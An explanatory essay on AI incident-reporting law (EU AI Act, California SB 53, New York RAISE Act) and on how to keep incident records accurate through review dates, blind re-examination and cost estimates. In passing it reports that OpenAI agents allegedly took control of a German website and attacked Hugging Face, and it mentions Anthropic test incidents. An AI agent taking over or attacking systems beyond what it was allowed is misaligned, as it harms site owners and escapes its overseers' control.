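The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists. The first report is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

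The first report covers what happened, the harm, the chain of events and the evidence. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. If something is unknown at first, the company must record that it is unknown. The company must keep its documents for at least five years.

The four-week updates are the most useful part for a record keeper because someone has to reopen the file even if no new evidence has arrived. But the updates are required only until the incident is "resolved", which can be read in more than one way. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's template asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so it could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. If a company treats an incident as resolved once the harm stops, the updates may end before anyone knows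 the cause. The final report would still be due, but act legal's summary doesn't include a duty to correct it afterwards.

The template also has no field to show whether a report is initial, interim or final. A reader who finds two reports that give different causes for the same failure would have to work out from the dates which one the company now stands by.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The first cases suggest that companies and regulators don't yet agree on which incidents count. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, September 2026) reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly taken control of a German website in May. OpenAI filed an incident report, but Hennis argues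 in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that the event doesn't obviously fit the legal definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the site was a dormant wiki.

OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A company that updates only its records of incidents it must legally report could therefore fail to update many others.

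### California and New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours, compared with fifteen days under California's SB 53. Both laws set a 24-hour limit for imminent danger. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Neither law requires a correction. Both New York's law and SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, provide that a developer who discovers more information after the first report "may file an amended report". New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one, but these penalties can hardly apply to failing to file an optional amendment.

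An incident report may not include a cause to correct. The reporting form in each state must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could complete all four parts without explaining why the incident happened.

| Rule | First report | Scheduled updates | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
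| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | None | A complete report must follow an incomplete one, with no deadline |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Every 4 weeks until resolved | Final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None | Optional |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | None | Optional |

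Both states also exempt the reports from public records laws. The public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, so editors of public databases can't rely on these reports to correct their entries.

A small change to the laws would fix much of this. They could require developers to file an amended report within a set time of learning that a cause they have stated is probably wrong. The forms would also need to ask for a cause and how certain the developer is of it.

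### Questions from a regulator

A regulator can also prompt an update by asking for one. In October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. The requests concerned the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the three Anthropic test incidents. The office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

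Questions like these make someone at the company reopen the file, but the recorded cause may still not change. A regulator that wants causes recorded more accurately has to ask about them directly, for example whether anyone has tested the suspected cause since the first report, and then check the answers. When New York's health department queried 29 death certificates that listed pneumonia, the hospital amended 28 of them, but only three of the new causes matched the code an independent reviewer assigned.

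### Linking new reports to existing records

New evidence often comes from someone who has never seen the record. In a US federal database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other people had also reported (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). AI developers who sign the Code of Practice must watch the press, research papers and incident databases for news of their own incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

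Someone then has to match each new report to its record. In the AI Incident Database, editors do this by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool to help them, built using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. The tool uses a small embedding model to rank incidents by how close they are in meaning to the new report's title and text.

On 475 reports that the model had not seen in training, the tool did far better than a standard keyword search:

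| Method | Right incident in the top three | Right incident in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Russo and colleagues' tool, title only | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Russo and colleagues' tool, title and text | 98.2% | 99.0% |

An editor who checked three suggestions for each report would miss the right incident for about one report in 55. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model on growing sets of reports, added in date order. Top-three accuracy was 92.1% with the earliest 571 reports, 88.3% with 1,713, and 95.3% with all 2,855. The researchers describe this as consistent improvement, but the dip suggests that accuracy could vary as a database grows.

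Live editing would be harder than the test, because every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so there was always a correct match to find. When a report describes a new incident, the tool will still list the most similar old ones, and the test doesn't show how well editors could tell that none of them matched. Russo and colleagues propose trying the tool in the database's real workflow next.

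The tool also can't detect whether a report contradicts the record. It would treat two articles about the hijacked account as similar even if one blamed the model and the other blamed the identity check. It should therefore open a review task for an editor and leave the entry unchanged.

It also won't reliably find other incidents with the same fault. An impostor and an honest customer could both get past the broken identity check, but accounts of the two incidents would share few details. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook causes that a report doesn't describe. Record keepers therefore still need the shared fault entries that connect such incidents.

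### A routine for reviewing records

Each record needs an owner responsible for keeping it up to date. The owner should be a post, such as "incident records editor", so that the job can pass to someone else when its holder leaves. The owner doesn't have to settle the cause alone, and should send technical questions to the engineers who investigated the incident, if they still work there.

Every "pending" or "probable" entry also needs a review date. Four weeks is a sensible interval for "pending", since companies that follow the Code of Practice already work to it. Six months is probably enough for "probable". If nothing has changed, the owner records the review date and sets the next one. After three reviews without progress, a "pending" entry should either get a new investigator or be marked "undetermined", with the reasons, because it could otherwise stay pending forever.

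Some events should reopen a record before its review date:

| Event | Records to reopen |
|---|---|
| A log, court filing or replay result arrives | The record it concerns |
| Someone changes the cause on a linked record | Every "presumed" entry that relies on it |
| An engineer finds a new fault | Every incident that involves the same software, including those marked "undetermined" |
| A regulator, victim or company questions the cause | The record in question |
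| A developer announces that it will retire a model | Every unsettled record that involves the model |

The last event is easy to overlook, but the notice period may be the last chance to replay the failure.

Similarly, Hennis points out that under the Code of Practice, serious incidents or near misses can require a developer to reassess its safety framework and can be grounds for updating its report on a model. But these provisions concern the model's risks, so the developer could update both documents and still leave the wrong cause in an old incident record.

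Review dates and triggers don't catch a confident mistake if no new evidence arrives. To find such mistakes, someone should re-examine a random sample of records each year without seeing the first answer. A reviewer who can see the first answer may simply agree with it, and the Agent Incident Registry's second reviewer could see it.

The owner withholds the stated cause, its certainty term and the reasons from the reviewer, and provides only the evidence that was on file when the certifier chose the cause. After the reviewer writes down a cause, the owner hands over all the evidence that has arrived since, and the reviewer names a cause again. If the first answer differs from the record, the certifier may have misjudged the evidence, and the remedy is training. If only the second differs, the record is probably out of date, and the remedy is better follow-up.

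The reviewer may also be the one who is wrong. Maryland had three pathologists judge every death, which most record keepers can't afford. It is cheaper to add a second blind reviewer only when the first disagrees with the record, and to have a third person compare the answers.

### A worked count for 200 records

Suppose a company holds 200 incident records at the end of the year. The cause is established in 44, probable in 78, presumed in 20, undetermined in 22 and pending in 24. In the other 12, nobody has asked. The company could track these measures:

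| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entries pending for more than 90 days | 9 of 24 pending | 38% |
| Reviews overdue | 17 of 102 pending or probable | 17% |
| Records in the commonest category | 64 of 142 with a stated cause | 45% |
| Causes established in that category | 10 of 64 | 16% |
| Causes established in all other categories | 34 of 78 | 44% |
| Contradicting evidence that nobody has answered | 3 of 10 records that received any | 30% |
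| Original cause wrong, according to the blind review | 5 of 40 sampled | 13% |

The age of pending entries matters more than their number. A busy month produces many new entries, but nine entries over 90 days old suggest that investigations have stalled.

Investigators have established the cause in only 16% of records in the most common category, compared with 44% elsewhere. The category's large share of records may simply reflect the company's products, but the low percentage is a warning sign. If the category is "model error", investigators may be choosing it whenever they are unsure, as physicians do with heart disease. The owner should include more of these records in the next blind review.

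The blind review found five wrong causes in a sample of 40 from the 142 records with a stated cause. At that rate, about 18 of the 142 would be wrong. Because the sample is small, the true number could reasonably be between about 8 and 37, so a drop from five errors one year to three the next would be weak evidence that the records had improved.

### Why a low amendment rate proves nothing

Of the ten records that received contradicting evidence, the company amended six and reviewed one without changing it. Six amendments in 200 records is a rate of 3%. A manager might present this as a sign of accurate records, but the rate depends on three things:

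amendment rate = share of causes that are wrong × share of those for which evidence arrives × share of those that someone then amends

Two companies with 200 records each can arrive at the same figure in very different ways:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong causes | 6 (3%) | 40 (20%) |
| Evidence of the error arrives | 6 (100%) | 20 (50%) |
| Someone amends the record | 6 (100%) | 6 (30%) |
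| Amendment rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong causes left | 0 | 34 |

The blind review can reveal the difference between these companies because it doesn't depend on evidence arriving or on anyone acting on it. The share of contradicting evidence left unanswered also helps, since it would be zero for Company A and 70% for Company B.

A high amendment rate is just as ambiguous. A company that must report within two days will often have to guess, so frequent amendments may show that it is following up properly.

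Any of these measures can mislead if managers reward staff for improving it. For example, investigators can reduce the age of pending entries simply by changing them all to "probable". The owner should therefore compare measures. If the age of pending entries falls while blind reviewers find more errors, investigators are probably closing cases too soon.

### What updating costs

Assume that each review of a pending entry takes 10 minutes and each review of a probable one takes 15. A blind re-examination takes two hours, and dealing with contradicting evidence takes three. For the company with 200 records, a year's work would be:

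| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pending entries, every four weeks | 24 × 13 × 10 minutes | 52 |
| Probable entries, twice a year | 78 × 2 × 15 minutes | 39 |
| Blind re-examination | 40 × 2 hours | 80 |
| Contradicting evidence | 10 × 3 hours | 30 |
| Total | | 201 |

That is about five weeks of one person's time, or an hour per record. An AI company can easily spare the time. A public database with few editors may not be able to, and could limit the routine to records of deaths and serious injuries and the records people cite most. Cutting the blind review to 20 records would save 40 hours but make its result even less precise.

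Legal risk may discourage companies from amending a record more than the hours of work involved. An amendment shows that an earlier statement was wrong, and its date shows when the company knew this. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because people who fear fines are less willing to report. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. To reduce this fear, the Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice.

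If a company's engineers knew the real cause but its record still blamed a user, the company could look much worse in court than if it had corrected the record. New York's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Legislators could similarly protect companies that promptly correct a recorded cause, while still punishing those that hide what they knew.

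Published statistics will also change. If 12 of the estimated 18 wrong causes were moved out of the most common category, its share would fall from 45% to 37%. Readers may lose confidence in figures that keep changing, and researchers who used the first version may have to redo their work.

Fixed revision dates make this easier to manage. A publisher could release a provisional table in January, showing how many entries are pending, and a final table a year later. After that, it would keep amending individual records but change the final table only to correct serious errors. Comparisons should use tables from the same stage. The newest year always has the most pending entries and the fewest amendments, so comparing its provisional table with the previous year's final one can make a category seem to grow or shrink only because investigators haven't finished.
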